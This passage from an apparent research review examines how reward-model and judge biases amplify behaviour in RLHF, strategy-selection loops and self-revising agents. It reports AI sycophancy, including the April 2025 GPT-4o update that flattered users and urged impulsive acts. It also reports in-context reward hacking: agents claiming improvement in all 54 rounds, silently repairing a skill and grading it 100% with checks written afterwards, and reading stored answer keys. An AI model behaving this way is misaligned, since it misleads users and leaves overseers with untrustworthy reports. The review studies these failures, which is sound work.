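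*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) takes a middle course, blending the original agent and the latest one into each round's reference. It raises the original's probabilities to the power α and the latest agent's to the power 1 − α. If the gap is constant, the total push can never exceed 1/α rounds' worth. With α at 0.5, the behaviour in the example can never pass 23%, the level a fully moving reference reaches in two rounds. With α at 0.1, the ceiling is 94%, and the agent is at 74% after ten rounds. A small pull towards the original agent therefore slows the rise considerably but does little to limit where it ends.

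All these figures assume that the reward gap stays at 0.5. But *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) describes a full round of RLHF as starting with the collection of preferences, and new preferences can change the gap. Comparisons of the new agent's answers may correct the gap if it came from an error in the reward model, but the next reward model will probably learn it again if it came from the raters' own taste.

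These rounds follow the same arithmetic as natural selection. In biology, a type spreads in proportion to how common it already is and how far its fitness exceeds the average. Shapira and colleagues show that as β increases smoothly, a behaviour's share p rises at a rate of p(1 − p) times its current reward gap, which is the two-type version of that rule. The covariance theorem matches the selection term of the Price equation, an identity from evolutionary theory. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) gives that term as the covariance of fitness and trait divided by mean fitness. The equation's other term covers traits that change as parents pass them on. Idealised training has no such term because it only makes existing answers more or less common. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* cautions that the Price equation is a form of accounting and doesn't by itself predict how a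 population will evolve. The covariance theorem is limited in the same way, because it converts scores into changes in behaviour but doesn't predict which behaviours will score well.

### Where the reward gap comes from

A reward model learns its reward gap from people's comparisons of answers. For sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues look at mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. They use mixed pairs because comparing two agreeing answers, or two correcting ones, doesn't show which kind raters prefer. The mixed-pair bias statistic is the average of the log-odds ln(P/(1 − P)) over all mixed pairs, where P is the probability that a rater picks the agreeing answer in a given pair. If people's choices fit the Bradley–Terry model and the reward model has unlimited data, this statistic equals the reward gap.

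The statistic averages log-odds rather than votes, so agreement can win most comparisons and still have a lower average score. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers each have a 60% chance of beating a correction, and the other 10% each have a 1% chance. Raters then pick agreement in 54% of mixed pairs. The first group adds 0.9 × 0.405 = 0.36 to the average log-odds, but the second adds 0.1 × (−4.60) = −0.46, so the reward gap is −0.09, in favour of correction.

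This offers very little protection, however, because exponential weights magnify high scores and give low ones almost no influence, so the 10% of terrible answers soon barely matter. In the example, the negative gap lowers the rate of agreement only while β is below about 0.1. At β = 1, training raises the agent's rate of agreement from 10% to 13%. It mostly replaces terrible agreeing answers with tolerable ones.

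Raters' preferences also predict the learned reward less reliably when their choices don't fit a single set of scores. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which the statistic is 0.32 but the fitted reward model has a gap of −0.07. They also prove a bound on how far the two can differ. If every probability on mixed pairs lies between 10% and 90%, and the reward model's probabilities are off by 2 percentage points on average, a statistic above 0.22 guarantees a positive gap. A uniform 60% preference for agreement exceeds that threshold, but a 55% preference doesn't.

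Raters might favour agreement because it feels supportive, even when they don't share the user's belief. They might also share the user's mistake and reward the answer that matches their own view. If many raters do the second, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but did not test it.

A bias that shifts ratings in one direction remains in the average however many people contribute, whereas independent errors around a stable preference tend to cancel as labels accumulate. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that stressful working conditions could cause such a shift by changing what raters reward over weeks of annotation. Raters under the same conditions might shift together, in which case checking whether they agree with one another would not reveal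 the bias. The paper describes how to audit for this effect but has no data yet on whether it occurs.

### Testing the prediction on sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement by adding a hint of the user's opinion to factual questions. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and tentatively guesses that it can. In others, the user challenges the model's first answer by asking whether it is sure. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, with roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored all 128.

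The reward models gave agreement a higher average score than correction on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. This rate was similar for all three models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. The models scored correction higher on most prompts, so optimising against them should reduce sycophancy on those prompts.

Instructions to support the user probably also made the answers sound warmer and more confident, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't control for length or emotional tone. Part of the gap may therefore be a preference for an encouraging style. Agreement also isn't always a failure in this dataset. In one prompt, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue. Finally, the even split of 64 and 64 can't be used to estimate how often an agent would agree without instructions, and the formula can't predict the size of a change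 without that share.

Shapira and colleagues next tested whether the measured gap predicted the direction of the change. They sorted the prompts by whether the gap was positive or negative. A different language model then drafted N answers to each prompt, without instructions to agree or correct, and the reward model selected the best. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts with a positive gap and less sycophantic on prompts with a negative gap. Some agreement between the two results was expected, since the same reward model measured the gap and selected the answers. The result is still useful because a gap measured on one model's staged answers predicted the direction of change for another model's ordinary ones.

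Shapira and colleagues also found that the second model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning. This doesn't fit the theory neatly, because the measured gap was negative on most prompts. The overall rise in sycophancy must therefore depend on how large the gaps were, how often the model already agreed, or something else that training changed.

### From the formula to real training

The theory assumes a reward model with unlimited data and an agent that reaches the exact optimum. It also assumes the agent can adjust its answers to each prompt independently, which a neural network with shared weights can't do. Actual training falls short of the optimum. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, describes PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, as only an approximate way to reach it, affected by sampling, variance and limits on the size of each update. These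 approximations could weaken the predicted change, or add reward hacking that the formula leaves out.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a formal, quantitative framework for describing which training pressures make a trait more common. The researchers verified it in experiments across reinforcement learning pipelines and models.

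If the formula correctly predicts the direction of the effect, a developer could cancel it with a penalty on agreement that Shapira and colleagues derive, but only after someone notices the gap.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI failed to notice a change of this kind in an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began to restore the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025).

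OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable answers.

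The weak-optimisation formula shows how this could happen without any signal becoming more biased. When a score is a weighted sum of signals, its reward gap is the same weighted sum of their gaps. Suppose, for illustration, that agreement scores 0.5 lower than correction on the main signal and 1.0 higher on user feedback. With weights of 0.9 on the main signal and 0.1 on user feedback, the combined gap is −0.35, and training reduces agreement. Changing the weights to 0.6 and 0.4 raises the gap to +0.10, and training then increases agreement. OpenAI published neither its weights nor any measurements of sycophancy before and after the update, so its account is consistent with this mechanism but can't confirm it.

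With thumbs-up data, the person who rates the answer is usually the one who wrote the prompt, which is the situation in which Shapira and colleagues expect the most bias. A user who holds a false belief is poorly placed to penalise an answer that repeats it.

Before release, OpenAI's standard behaviour tests generally gave good results, but none of the tests it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. The trial was not an independent check on the new reward signal, because OpenAI's trials rely on measures such as thumbs-up feedback, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model that had learned to please users at the expense of accuracy would probably do well on these measures.

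## Agents that choose among strategies: preference, chance and lock-in

Amplification is simple to look for in an agent that only chooses among fixed strategies, because all it learns is a short list of weights. In May and June 2026, Liu ran a series of experiments on such agents to measure how a judge's preferences pass into an agent's choices, which Liu calls "evaluator preference coupling". Many of the reported effects are large, but most are no larger than a judge that flips coins would produce.

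### The experiment

DeepSeek-chat answers the tasks. Its eleven strategies include "Derive the answer from first principles" and "Think outside the box". Liu wrote eight of them for text tasks, such as explaining how a vaccine works, and three for visual tasks. In most runs the visual tasks are also plain text, such as describing how to compose a photograph of a sunset.

Each of the eleven strategies starts with a weight of 1/11. The agent multiplies the drawn strategy's weight by 1.08 if its answer beats the step-by-step answer and by 0.96 if it loses, then rescales all the weights to add up to 1. Step-by-step is both the fixed opponent and one of the eleven strategies, so the judge sometimes compares two answers written under the same instruction.

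One of Liu's two measures is the concentration index, the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. It is 0 when all eleven weights are equal and about 3.16 when one strategy has all the weight.

The coupling coefficient γ comes from four phases of training, usually of 30 rounds each. The agent trains on text tasks from equal weights, and separately on visual tasks from equal weights. It then takes the weights from the text phase and trains on visual tasks, and takes the weights from the visual phase and trains on text. In the text-to-visual direction,

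γ = ‖w(text, then visual) − w(visual only)‖ / ‖w(visual only)‖,

where w is the list of weights and the bars stand for the square root of the sum of squares. If the text phase left no trace, Liu reasons, the two lists should be close and γ should be near 0. Liu calls an average above 0.5 strong coupling. The reasoning assumes that two runs on the same tasks would end in roughly the same place, and in this kind of loop they often don't.

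### Lock-in without a preference

If a strategy wins a fraction p of its comparisons, its weight changes by an average of 8p − 4(1 − p) per cent per draw. Liu (2026) points out in *Calibrating the Evaluator* that this change is positive whenever p exceeds one third. A strategy that loses 60 per cent of the time therefore still gains an average of 0.8 per cent per draw before rescaling.

With a coin-flip judge, every strategy wins half its comparisons and gains 2% per draw. Rescaling takes that gain from the other strategies. The agent draws the leading strategy most often, so that strategy gets most of the gains and tends to pull further ahead.

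Equal steps, such as 1.06 for a win and 0.94 for a loss, remove this pull because the average change from a coin flip is then zero. Luck still matters because a strategy that loses its first few flips is rarely drawn again and has few chances to recover.

How fast luck takes over depends on whether a win multiplies a strategy's weight or adds to it, and papers differ on this. *EPC* (2026), which sets out a standard protocol for the same experiment, gives a rule that adds 0.08 to the weight after a win and subtracts 0.04 after a loss. Before rescaling, a win raises a starting weight of 9.1% to 9.8% if it multiplies the weight by 1.08, and to 17.1% if it adds 0.08.

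Under the additive rule, coin flips concentrate the weights quickly even though no strategy gains on average. Let Q be the sum of the squared weights, which is the probability that two independent draws pick the same strategy. When a round changes the drawn weight by a, rescaling divides every weight by 1 + a. Averaged over which strategy the agent draws, the round multiplies 1 − Q by

(1 + 2a) / (1 + a)².

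That factor is 0.9945 for a win and 0.9983 for a loss, or 0.9964 on average. This ignores a minimum weight of 0.001, which has little effect here. Q therefore rises from 9% at the start to 14% after 16 rounds, 27% after 60 and 41% after 120. Each run drifts towards a few strategies, but different runs favour different ones, so every strategy still averages 1/11 over many runs. Equal steps of 0.06 give the same result under this rule because their average factor is also 0.9964.

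### The concentration results

Liu's index was 1.464 with GPT-4o as judge, about twice the 0.716 with coin flips. It was 0.461 when DeepSeek judged its own answers. The 0.251 from the correctness check is partly based on coin flips, which Liu used for the visual tasks because they had no right answers.

These figures don't fit the rule described in Liu's paper. The table compares them with what each rule can produce in 16 rounds, starting from equal weights.

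| | Multiplying rule | Adding rule | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest possible share for one strategy | 25.5% | 73% | 48.4% (GPT-4o) |
| Highest possible index | 0.57 | 2.24 | 1.464 (GPT-4o) |
| Typical index with coin flips | 0.07 | 0.75 | 0.716 (coin flips) |

Even if one strategy won sixteen times in a row, the multiplying rule would not produce a figure as high as the coin-flip one, let alone GPT-4o's. The adding rule can produce the GPT-4o figure and comes close to the coin-flip one. The experiments most likely used the adding rule, though this is an inference from the numbers.

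The same arithmetic undermines Liu's secondary finding that visual tasks produce more collapse than text tasks, which is based on an index of 1.464 for visual tasks and 1.348 for text. The two kinds of task alternated within a single run. Undoing one additive win for step-by-step from the final weights gives an index of 1.348, so the "text" figure is probably the same run's index one round earlier.

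GPT-4o's index of 1.464 still looks higher than chance would produce, though it comes from a single run of 16 verdicts. In a later set of ten runs with DeepSeek judging itself, Liu found an average index of 0.741 with a standard deviation of 0.195. If coin-flip runs vary about as much, GPT-4o's index is more than three standard deviations above the coin-flip average.

Self-judging looks no different from judging by coin flip. Its average of 0.741 is almost exactly what the adding rule gives with random verdicts, and the earlier 0.461 is within the range of single runs. The later runs don't support Liu's reading of 0.461 as a sign that a model judging itself may preserve variety.

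### Coupling that vanished and came back

In May 2026, eight runs with GPT-4o as judge gave an average γ of 1.176 from text to visual and 1.089 in the other direction. Liu repeated the eight runs in June with the same named version of GPT-4o, and γ was exactly 0 in both directions in every run. Liu called an unannounced update by OpenAI the only plausible explanation and concluded that such measurements can become outdated within weeks.

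Strong coupling returned on 27 June. Five runs with unequal steps gave 1.254 and 0.948, and five with equal steps gave 1.007 and 1.114. Liu had earlier found a γ of 0 in all eight runs with equal steps, and now attributed that result to the same supposed update.

A change in GPT-4o's preferences could hardly make γ exactly zero eight times in a row, though it could weaken or redirect the coupling. An exact zero requires two separately trained lists of weights to match to the last digit. Even a judge with no preference would move the weights, because it would still have to pick a winner. Settling on a single strategy, which Liu suggested the agent had done in some other runs, wouldn't give zero either. If one strategy were drawn and won in every round, γ would still be about 0.09 with phases of 30 rounds and 0.02 with phases of 50.

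If no verdict ever changes a weight, each strategy ends every phase at 1/11 and γ is exactly 0. Under the protocol in *EPC*, a reply that the program can't read as "A" or "B" counts as a tie and changes no weights. A failed call to the judge or a change in how the judge formats its reply could have the same effect.

Other evidence supports this. When an unpaid account interrupted an experiment with Qwen-plus as judge, Liu counted only the five non-zero runs out of seven as valid. In the June audit, Liu also excluded as a "data artifact" a GPT-4o run whose index and accuracy were both 0, but kept the eight runs with a γ of 0 as evidence that the model had changed.

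The pattern of zeros is also suspicious. In 30 runs with a Qwen model, γ was 0 in 83% of runs and averaged 0.187 overall, so the remaining runs must have averaged about 1.1. When DeepSeek judged itself, γ was 0 in 29 of 30 runs and 0.996 in the other. A judge with weak preferences should produce intermediate values. These results look like a mixture of runs that worked and runs that didn't.

Liu first interpreted the zeros from self-judging as near-complete immunity to coupling, and later as a possible sign that DeepSeek can't tell the answers apart. But in the ten runs where DeepSeek judged itself and the index averaged 0.741, the weights clearly moved, which fits neither interpretation.

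A silent update remains possible, but the model would have had to change and then change back within weeks. The May and June batches also used a different reseller of access to GPT-4o from the runs of 27 June. Liu describes the later runs as a replication through the official API, but *EPC* lists both routes as third-party gateways and cautions that measurements made through such gateways may reflect the gateway instead of the model.

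### What a γ above 1 means

Coin flips can also produce the strong results. Under the adding rule, the weights after the visual-only phase would then come from 30 random rounds, and the weights after text and then visual from 60 separate random rounds. The expected squared distance between the two sets of weights is Q₆₀ + Q₃₀ − 2/11, where the subscripts count rounds. With Q₆₀ = 0.268 and Q₃₀ = 0.184, this comes to 0.270. Dividing by Q₃₀ and taking the square root gives a typical γ of about 1.2.

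Liu classes four average text-to-visual coefficients as strong: 1.176 for GPT-4o, 1.145 for GPT-4o-mini with real images, 1.082 for a model on the DashScope service and 1.059 for Qwen3.7-plus. All are slightly below the coin-flip estimate.

These judges may still have preferences, but γ can't show whether they do. A consistent preference can even lower γ. If a judge favours step-by-step on every kind of task, the agent ends up with step-by-step whatever it trained on first, so the two lists of weights become more alike. γ therefore doesn't measure the size of a bias, and a high value may mean only that the effects of early chance persisted.

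An early result that Liu called strategy inversion illustrates this. In one run, the agent trained on text tasks came to favour synthesising several perspectives, and the agent trained on visual tasks came to favour a step-by-step strategy. Each agent kept its favourite when it then trained on the other kind of task, so synthesis now led on visual tasks and step-by-step led on text. Later runs did not consistently repeat the pattern.

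Liu's controls don't rule out luck either. Removing step-by-step from the candidate strategies left γ at 1.04 and 1.08 over ten runs, which Liu took to confirm that the fixed opponent was not causing the effect. Random verdicts would pass the same test. Liu also found smaller shifts when both phases used the same kind of task. If that control compares the second phase with the phase it continued from, random verdicts would also give smaller shifts, because the two lists share their first 30 rounds.

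In *Contagion Networks*, Liu (2026) did measure γ with a coin-flip judge, but in a different set-up with five strategies, 20 rounds and agents that judge one another. γ averaged 0.134 with coin flips and 0.202 with real judges. With six pairs of agents in each condition, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.18), and Liu accepts that individual coefficients can't be separated from noise at that sample size. These values can't serve as a baseline for the eleven-strategy experiments, which use more strategies and a different update procedure.

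The same paper reports that a majority vote of three judges reduced γ by 69% on average over four runs. In the run that the paper details, γ fell from 0.264 to 0.073, which is below the coin-flip average. Cancelling out the judges' preferences should lower γ only to about the coin-flip level, so some of the drop is probably chance.

### Weighting verdicts by confidence

In a calibration study, Liu tried to reduce coupling by asking the judge for the probability c that the candidate's answer is better, instead of a choice between A and B. The update then adds 0.08 × (2c − 1) to the weight, so the weight stays the same when c is 0.5 and moves by the full 0.08 when the judge is certain. Over five seeds (independent runs of each version), γ fell by 20% for text to visual (from 0.924 to 0.744) and by 49% for visual to text (from 1.580 to 0.806). Liu attributes this to the roughly 31% of verdicts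 in which the judge's confidence was between 0.4 and 0.6, which now hardly change the weight.

As described, the study's standard version multiplies a weight by 1.08, while its confidence version adds at most 0.08. If the standard version also used the adding rule, as the other results suggest, the two versions still differ in step size. The judge's average confidence was 0.58 in one direction and 0.64 in the other. Given the reported spread around these averages, a typical step in the confidence version was between 0.02 and 0.025, compared with an average of 0.06 in the standard version.

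Smaller steps reduce γ whether or not the judge's confidence is informative. By the same calculation as before, random verdicts with steps of this size would give a γ of roughly 0.7 to 0.8, close to the 0.744 and 0.806 that Liu measured. Liu suggests that the remaining 0.8 may be the lowest distortion achievable with this judge, but it may instead result from 30 rounds of small random steps.

Liu ran a control with equal steps of 0.06, which narrowed the reductions to 14% and 21%. Those steps are still more than twice as large as the typical confidence-weighted step. A fair control would shrink the steps in the standard version until the average movement matched, which would show whether weighting by confidence has any further effect.

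The study's abstract lists DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the agent and GLM5.2 as the judge, but its description of the set-up lists DeepSeek-chat and GPT-4o. The study also reports the reduction as both 20–49% and 23–31%.

### What the judge was comparing

Only GPT-4o's concentration on step-by-step looks stronger than chance, and it is unclear what GPT-4o preferred. Liu compared 60 answers, one for each combination of six strategies and ten tasks. On a scale where 1 means identical, the overlap was 0.066 between answers that shared a strategy and 0.061 between answers that didn't. Liu concludes that the strategies had little effect on content and that the judge was probably rewarding format. But this test is weak because two answers that shared a strategy were always about different tasks, which almost guaranteed low overlap. Comparing repeated answers to the same task would show more clearly what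 each strategy changes.

The judge may have seen little of each answer. The reference prompt in *EPC* shows it only the first 300 characters, about a fifth of an average step-by-step answer in Liu's sample, and prints the name of the strategy beside each answer. If the GPT-4o run used this prompt, the judge could have been favouring the label "step_by_step". Hiding the names would show whether it was.

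The order of the answers is another possible cause. The reference prompt always puts the candidate first, though Liu describes alternating the order in the original experiment. If the judge tends to prefer the first answer, a fixed order would give every candidate an advantage, including step-by-step when it is compared with itself.

### Designing a better test

As of December 2026, no independent group appears to have published a replication. Single runs also call for caution, because in Liu's related experiment on agents that learn from stored examples, one run scored 11.45 for the spread of a preference for authoritative-sounding text, while all 15 controlled repeats scored 0 (Liu, 2026, *Memory Contagion*).

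A better experiment would first count how many verdicts changed a weight. Runs in which none did are missing data and should not be averaged in as zeros. *EPC* already asks researchers to report the share of unreadable replies, which would have exposed the problem if failed calls were counted as unreadable. Treating missing data as zeros can also distort comparisons across judges. *Mapping the Evaluation Frontier* (2026) describes a trade-off across eleven conditions in which unbiased judges (γ near 0) leave agents with the most varied strategies. Failed runs would produce the same pattern, because weights that never move give both a γ of 0 and maximum variety.

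A coin-flip judge should run through the same code, for the same number of rounds, as every real judge. *EPC* includes one in its software tests, but its published reference values don't include γ for a coin-flip judge. Because single runs vary so much, researchers need the spread of the coin-flip results as well as their average. With a standard deviation of about 0.2 in the index, ten runs would be enough to estimate a judge's average to within roughly 0.12.

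Which strategy wins is more informative than either of Liu's measures. The same strategy should win run after run if the judge really prefers it, but the winner should vary if luck decides. Comparing the winning strategy's final share of the agent's choices with the rate at which the judge prefers it, on answers of equal quality, would show whether the agent amplified the judge's preference or only reproduced it. For this comparison, the judge needs to see whole answers in both orders, without strategy names, and step-by-step should not be compared with itself.

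Researchers can test whether the judge has changed without running the loop. They can record its choices on a few hundred pairs of answers, then give it the same pairs a month later through the same connection. If its choices are the same, a different result from the loop must have another cause.

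## Rewriting work in response to a judge

An agent that revises its work for a judge can adapt through its prompt alone, without training or stored strategy weights, because each round's comments and scores go into the prompt for the next draft. If the comments describe what would raise the score, each revision moves towards a higher score, whether or not the work improves. Researchers call this kind of reward hacking in-context reward hacking.

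No KL penalty keeps the agent near its first draft, and feedback in a prompt can change its answers substantially. Ming, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Helpful Agent Meets Deceptive Judge*, had models answer multiple-choice science questions and then told them, with no evidence, that their answers looked wrong. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 96.5% to 76.0% after one round, even though it was instructed to revise only when the criticism warranted it. The reasoning model o4-mini fell only from 98% to 93%. Invented evidence could do more damage. Qwen-2.5-32B lost about 6 points when the judge gave no evidence and 22 when it cited made-up studies. Ming and colleagues built these judges to mislead, so the figures show how much feedback can change an agent's answers but don't measure the effect of an ordinary judge.

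### Five rounds of essay editing

In their essay experiment, Pan and colleagues were the first to compare a judge inside such a loop with human readers who used the same rubric. They started from 23 essays written by people, and let the author and the judge each see either one or three previous rounds. Running all four combinations on each essay gave 92 sequences for GPT-3.5 and 92 for GPT-4, both now old models. They also hired 23 annotators with a background in the humanities. Three of them scored each essay, and no annotator saw two essays from the same sequence.

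When GPT-3.5 both judged and revised the essays, its scores were close to the human annotators' on the originals and rose above them only with revision. The human scores fell in the last round. Grammar and punctuation was the only part of the rubric on which both sets of scores kept rising. On the other parts, such as depth and style, the human scores stalled after the first revision or declined in the last few.

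One published sequence begins with an essay about leading a school choral speaking team, which ends with a joke about reaching the top three. After the first revision, the judge asked for deeper reflection on how the experience had shaped the writer's leadership style. The author reworded parts of the opening paragraph and added two sentences after the joke to say that the experience had shaped the writer's understanding of leadership and influenced their leadership style. The judge praised the deeper reflection and raised the depth score from 7 to 9. In the next round, the author returned the essay unchanged and the judge lowered the detail score from 9 to 7, so individual scores are also quite noisy.

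The GPT-3.5 judge that saw each essay on its own stayed close to the human scores, so the inflated scores depended on the conversation. Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and the judge, being the same model, misread the rubric in the same ways and drift towards essays that both overrate. This can't be the whole explanation, because the judge that saw only the essay would also have made any mistake that came from the model's weights alone. A judge that sees its own request next to the resulting edit may give credit for following the request, even if the added sentences aren't any good.

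That explanation doesn't fit all the results either. A judge with three rounds of history could still see its earlier requests when the author saw only one round, yet the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores was no longer statistically significant when the two saw different amounts of history. The amount of history isn't enough to explain the difference, because the gap was clear when both saw one round and wider when both saw three. Pan and colleagues conclude that sharing the same context matters more than its length. However, each setting had only 23 sequences, and finding a significant gap in one setting but not in another doesn't establish that the two gaps differ. Comparing the gaps directly would be a better test.

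The effect was smaller with GPT-4. The scores it gave as judge were still higher than the human scores, but the human scores also rose in later rounds. A comparison of two models isn't enough to attribute the difference to capability. Because the author and the judge were always the same model, the experiment also can't show whether a different judge would have helped.

### Side effects and self-preference

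A loop can also cause harm that the judge never scores. Pan and colleagues contrast their result with *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024), by Alexander Pan, Erik Jones, Meena Jagadeesan and Jacob Steinhardt. In that paper's experiment, a model repeatedly rewrote tweets to make them more engaging, and they also became more toxic, as measured with simulated readers. This could happen even if the judge was right about engagement, because the score left out toxicity.

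Self-preference may also make the bias grow when a model grades its own revisions. It can influence how the agent revises only if the judge's bonus for its own writing grows as the text becomes more like the model's style, because a fixed bonus would raise every revision's score equally. The bonus is likely to grow when someone else wrote the first draft, since each rewrite replaces more of the original phrasing. It should stop growing once the whole text is in the model's style.

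Xu and colleagues studied self-refinement in *Pride and Prejudice* (2024), using six model families, four languages and three tasks. They compared the scores that models gave their own revisions with mostly automatic measures of quality, and found that the models generally overrated their own work. The revised text became more fluent, but translations did not necessarily become more accurate, and sentences that had to include a list of concepts did not necessarily include more of them. They conclude that models tend to favour text in their own style, and that larger models are more resistant to this bias.

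Self-preference explains little of the essay result, though. The GPT-3.5 judge that saw each essay alone would have had the same preference for GPT-3.5's style, but it didn't inflate the scores. Liu's agent that judged itself doesn't add evidence of self-preference either, since its weights moved about as much as coin flips would have moved them.

### Agents that grade their own progress

Agents increasingly work for long periods without a person checking each step, and some judge whether their own changes are improvements. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) tested this with an agent that edited a website to attract more sign-ups. A simulator that the agent couldn't access calculated the sign-ups from features of the site, such as page size, text length and the number of steps in the form.

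Park and Choi tested three gates, each of which decided after every round whether to keep the agent's change or roll it back. Each gate had three runs of six rounds. The first gate relied on the agent's own opinion. The second was a separate, stronger model that read the files and the change but not the sign-up figures. The third kept a change only if simulated sign-ups rose. The site began with an average of 33 sign-ups.

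| What decided | Unhelpful changes kept | Helpful changes kept | Highest sign-ups | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's opinion | 10 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 95 | 77 |
| A stronger model | 4 of 10 | 5 of 8 | 100 | 87 |
| Simulated sign-ups | 0 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 113 | 113 |

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, including the 30 in which sign-ups did not rise. In one run, its first three changes removed needless steps and added a clear headline and button, which took sign-ups from 33 to 104. It then added a testimonial and other standard marketing devices, and sign-ups fell to 91. The agent kept applying its own idea of good marketing after that idea had stopped raising sign-ups. This isn't amplification of a judge's preference, because the gate kept every change and so put no pressure on the agent.

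The stronger model made similar judgments. It approved a new banner with a list of benefits, even though its instructions included a warning about such decorative edits. The banner made the page heavier, which reduced sign-ups by 23. The evidence that the model could tell good changes from bad ones is weak, because keeping 9 of the 18 changes at random would do at least as well about a third of the time.

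Park and Choi argue that the stronger model failed because nothing in the files showed how the simulated visitors would react. To test this, they replaced the agent's goal with five requirements that anyone could check in the files, such as a form with exactly three steps and between 40 and 80 words of text. The stronger model then made no errors. Still, half of the changes that the agent accepted based on its own opinion achieved nothing.

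The visitors were simulated, so the model's marketing advice might suit real people better than these results suggest. The simulator also wrongly rewarded the agent for removing email verification, a change the stronger model had rejected because the extra sign-ups would be unverified.

Self-grading can fail more crudely when the agent controls what the grade measures. In *AEVAL* (2026), an agent was supposed to test a skill, which is a set of written instructions for a type of task. The first run failed because a configuration entry was missing. The agent edited the skill without reporting the change, ran it again and gave it 100% on checks it wrote after seeing the corrected output. The grade reflected the agent's ability to repair the skill and didn't show that the original had failed. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports that agents in commercial use scored 100% by reading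 stored answer keys, when their true rate was 68%.

### Skill libraries and false passes

Many agents now write their own skills, store them and add them to the prompt for later tasks. The model's weights stay the same, but a bad verdict can influence work long after the conversation that produced it. In *When Self-Evolution Backfires* (2026), an agent kept every skill it wrote over five rounds of command-line tasks. Its success rate rose, then fell back to roughly its first-round level. Deleting a bad skill didn't undo the damage, because the agent had already used it as a reference when writing others.

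An agent can discard skills that keep failing only if it notices the failures. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Curator*, studied what happens when it doesn't. They started from exact grades and deliberately corrupted them, so they knew which verdicts were wrong. Most of the study used report writing, with code generation as a cross-check. The agent still discarded bad skills under symmetric noise, which turns passes into failures as often as the reverse. It stopped discarding them once false passes, in which failed work is marked as a success, exceeded a sharp threshold.

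The reason is clear from the rule that the same group used in an earlier system, described by Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Ratchet*. After at least 100 trials, the agent retires a skill if

(successes − failures) / trials ≤ −0.10,

which means that at least 55% of the recorded results are failures. Suppose work with a certain skill really fails with probability q, and the judge passes a fraction a of the failures but never fails good work. The recorded failure rate is then q(1 − a). For a skill that fails 80% of the time, this drops below 55% once a exceeds 31%. With symmetric noise at rate e, the recorded rate is q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e, because some successes now count as failures and partly replace the hidden ones. The table gives the error rate above which each kind of error keeps a bad skill in the library.

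| True failure rate of the skill | False passes only | Symmetric noise |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8% | 25% |
| 70% | 21% | 38% |
| 80% | 31% | 42% |
| 90% | 39% | 44% |
| 100% | 45% | 45% |

Under this rule, symmetric noise can also protect a bad skill, but the error rate must be higher unless the skill always fails. The difference in error rate is greatest for moderately bad skills.

Once the judge is past the threshold, more trials make the agent more likely to keep a failing skill. If the judge passes 40% of failures, the skill that fails 80% of the time has an expected recorded failure rate of 48%. The agent would still retire it by luck about one time in ten if it checked after 100 trials, but almost never if it checked after 1,000.

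According to *The Blind Curator*, the agent stopped retiring bad skills in both kinds of task unless its grader gave almost no false passes. This often had no visible effect on quality, and the agent's work got worse only where false passes also kept it from writing new skills. *Ratchet* suggests how that could happen. Its agent writes a new skill only after finding at least three failures with the same pattern, and a failure marked as a pass isn't counted. Where the agent in *The Blind Curator* kept writing new skills, average performance held steady, so a developer watching the average wouldn't notice the problem.

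This steady performance seems to conflict with the decline in *When Self-Evolution Backfires*. Ratchet's cap on library size may explain the difference. It keeps at most 50 active skills and drops the lowest-scoring one to make room, so some turnover continues even if retirement stops.

It is also unclear how much retirement contributes when the grades are correct. Ratchet raised Claude Opus 4.7's success rate on difficult coding problems from 26% to 58% over 100 rounds, and making retirement much stricter eliminated the gain. But none of the eight variations Zhang and colleagues tested switched retirement off. Their theoretical guarantee is also weak. At the default settings, it ensures only that performance won't fall more than 35 percentage points below the rate without skills, which rules out nothing when that rate is 26%. The guarantee also assumes that the retirement score measures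 how much a skill improves performance, but the score measures how often work with the skill succeeds. If a model succeeds 90% of the time unaided and a skill cuts that to 60%, the skill scores +0.2 and stays, even with a perfect judge.

False passes do harm even without a library. In one test in *SkillTV-Bench* (2026), a judge marked up to ten attempts at a task as passes or failures, and a program picked one of the passes at random, so each failed attempt marked as a pass made a successful pick less likely. Refined judging instructions cut false passes from 105 to 71, and the chosen attempt succeeded 45.5% of the time, compared with 33.9% for the same type of judge without such instructions. An earlier version of the instructions had lowered the success rate to 30.4%.

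### A judge from another model family

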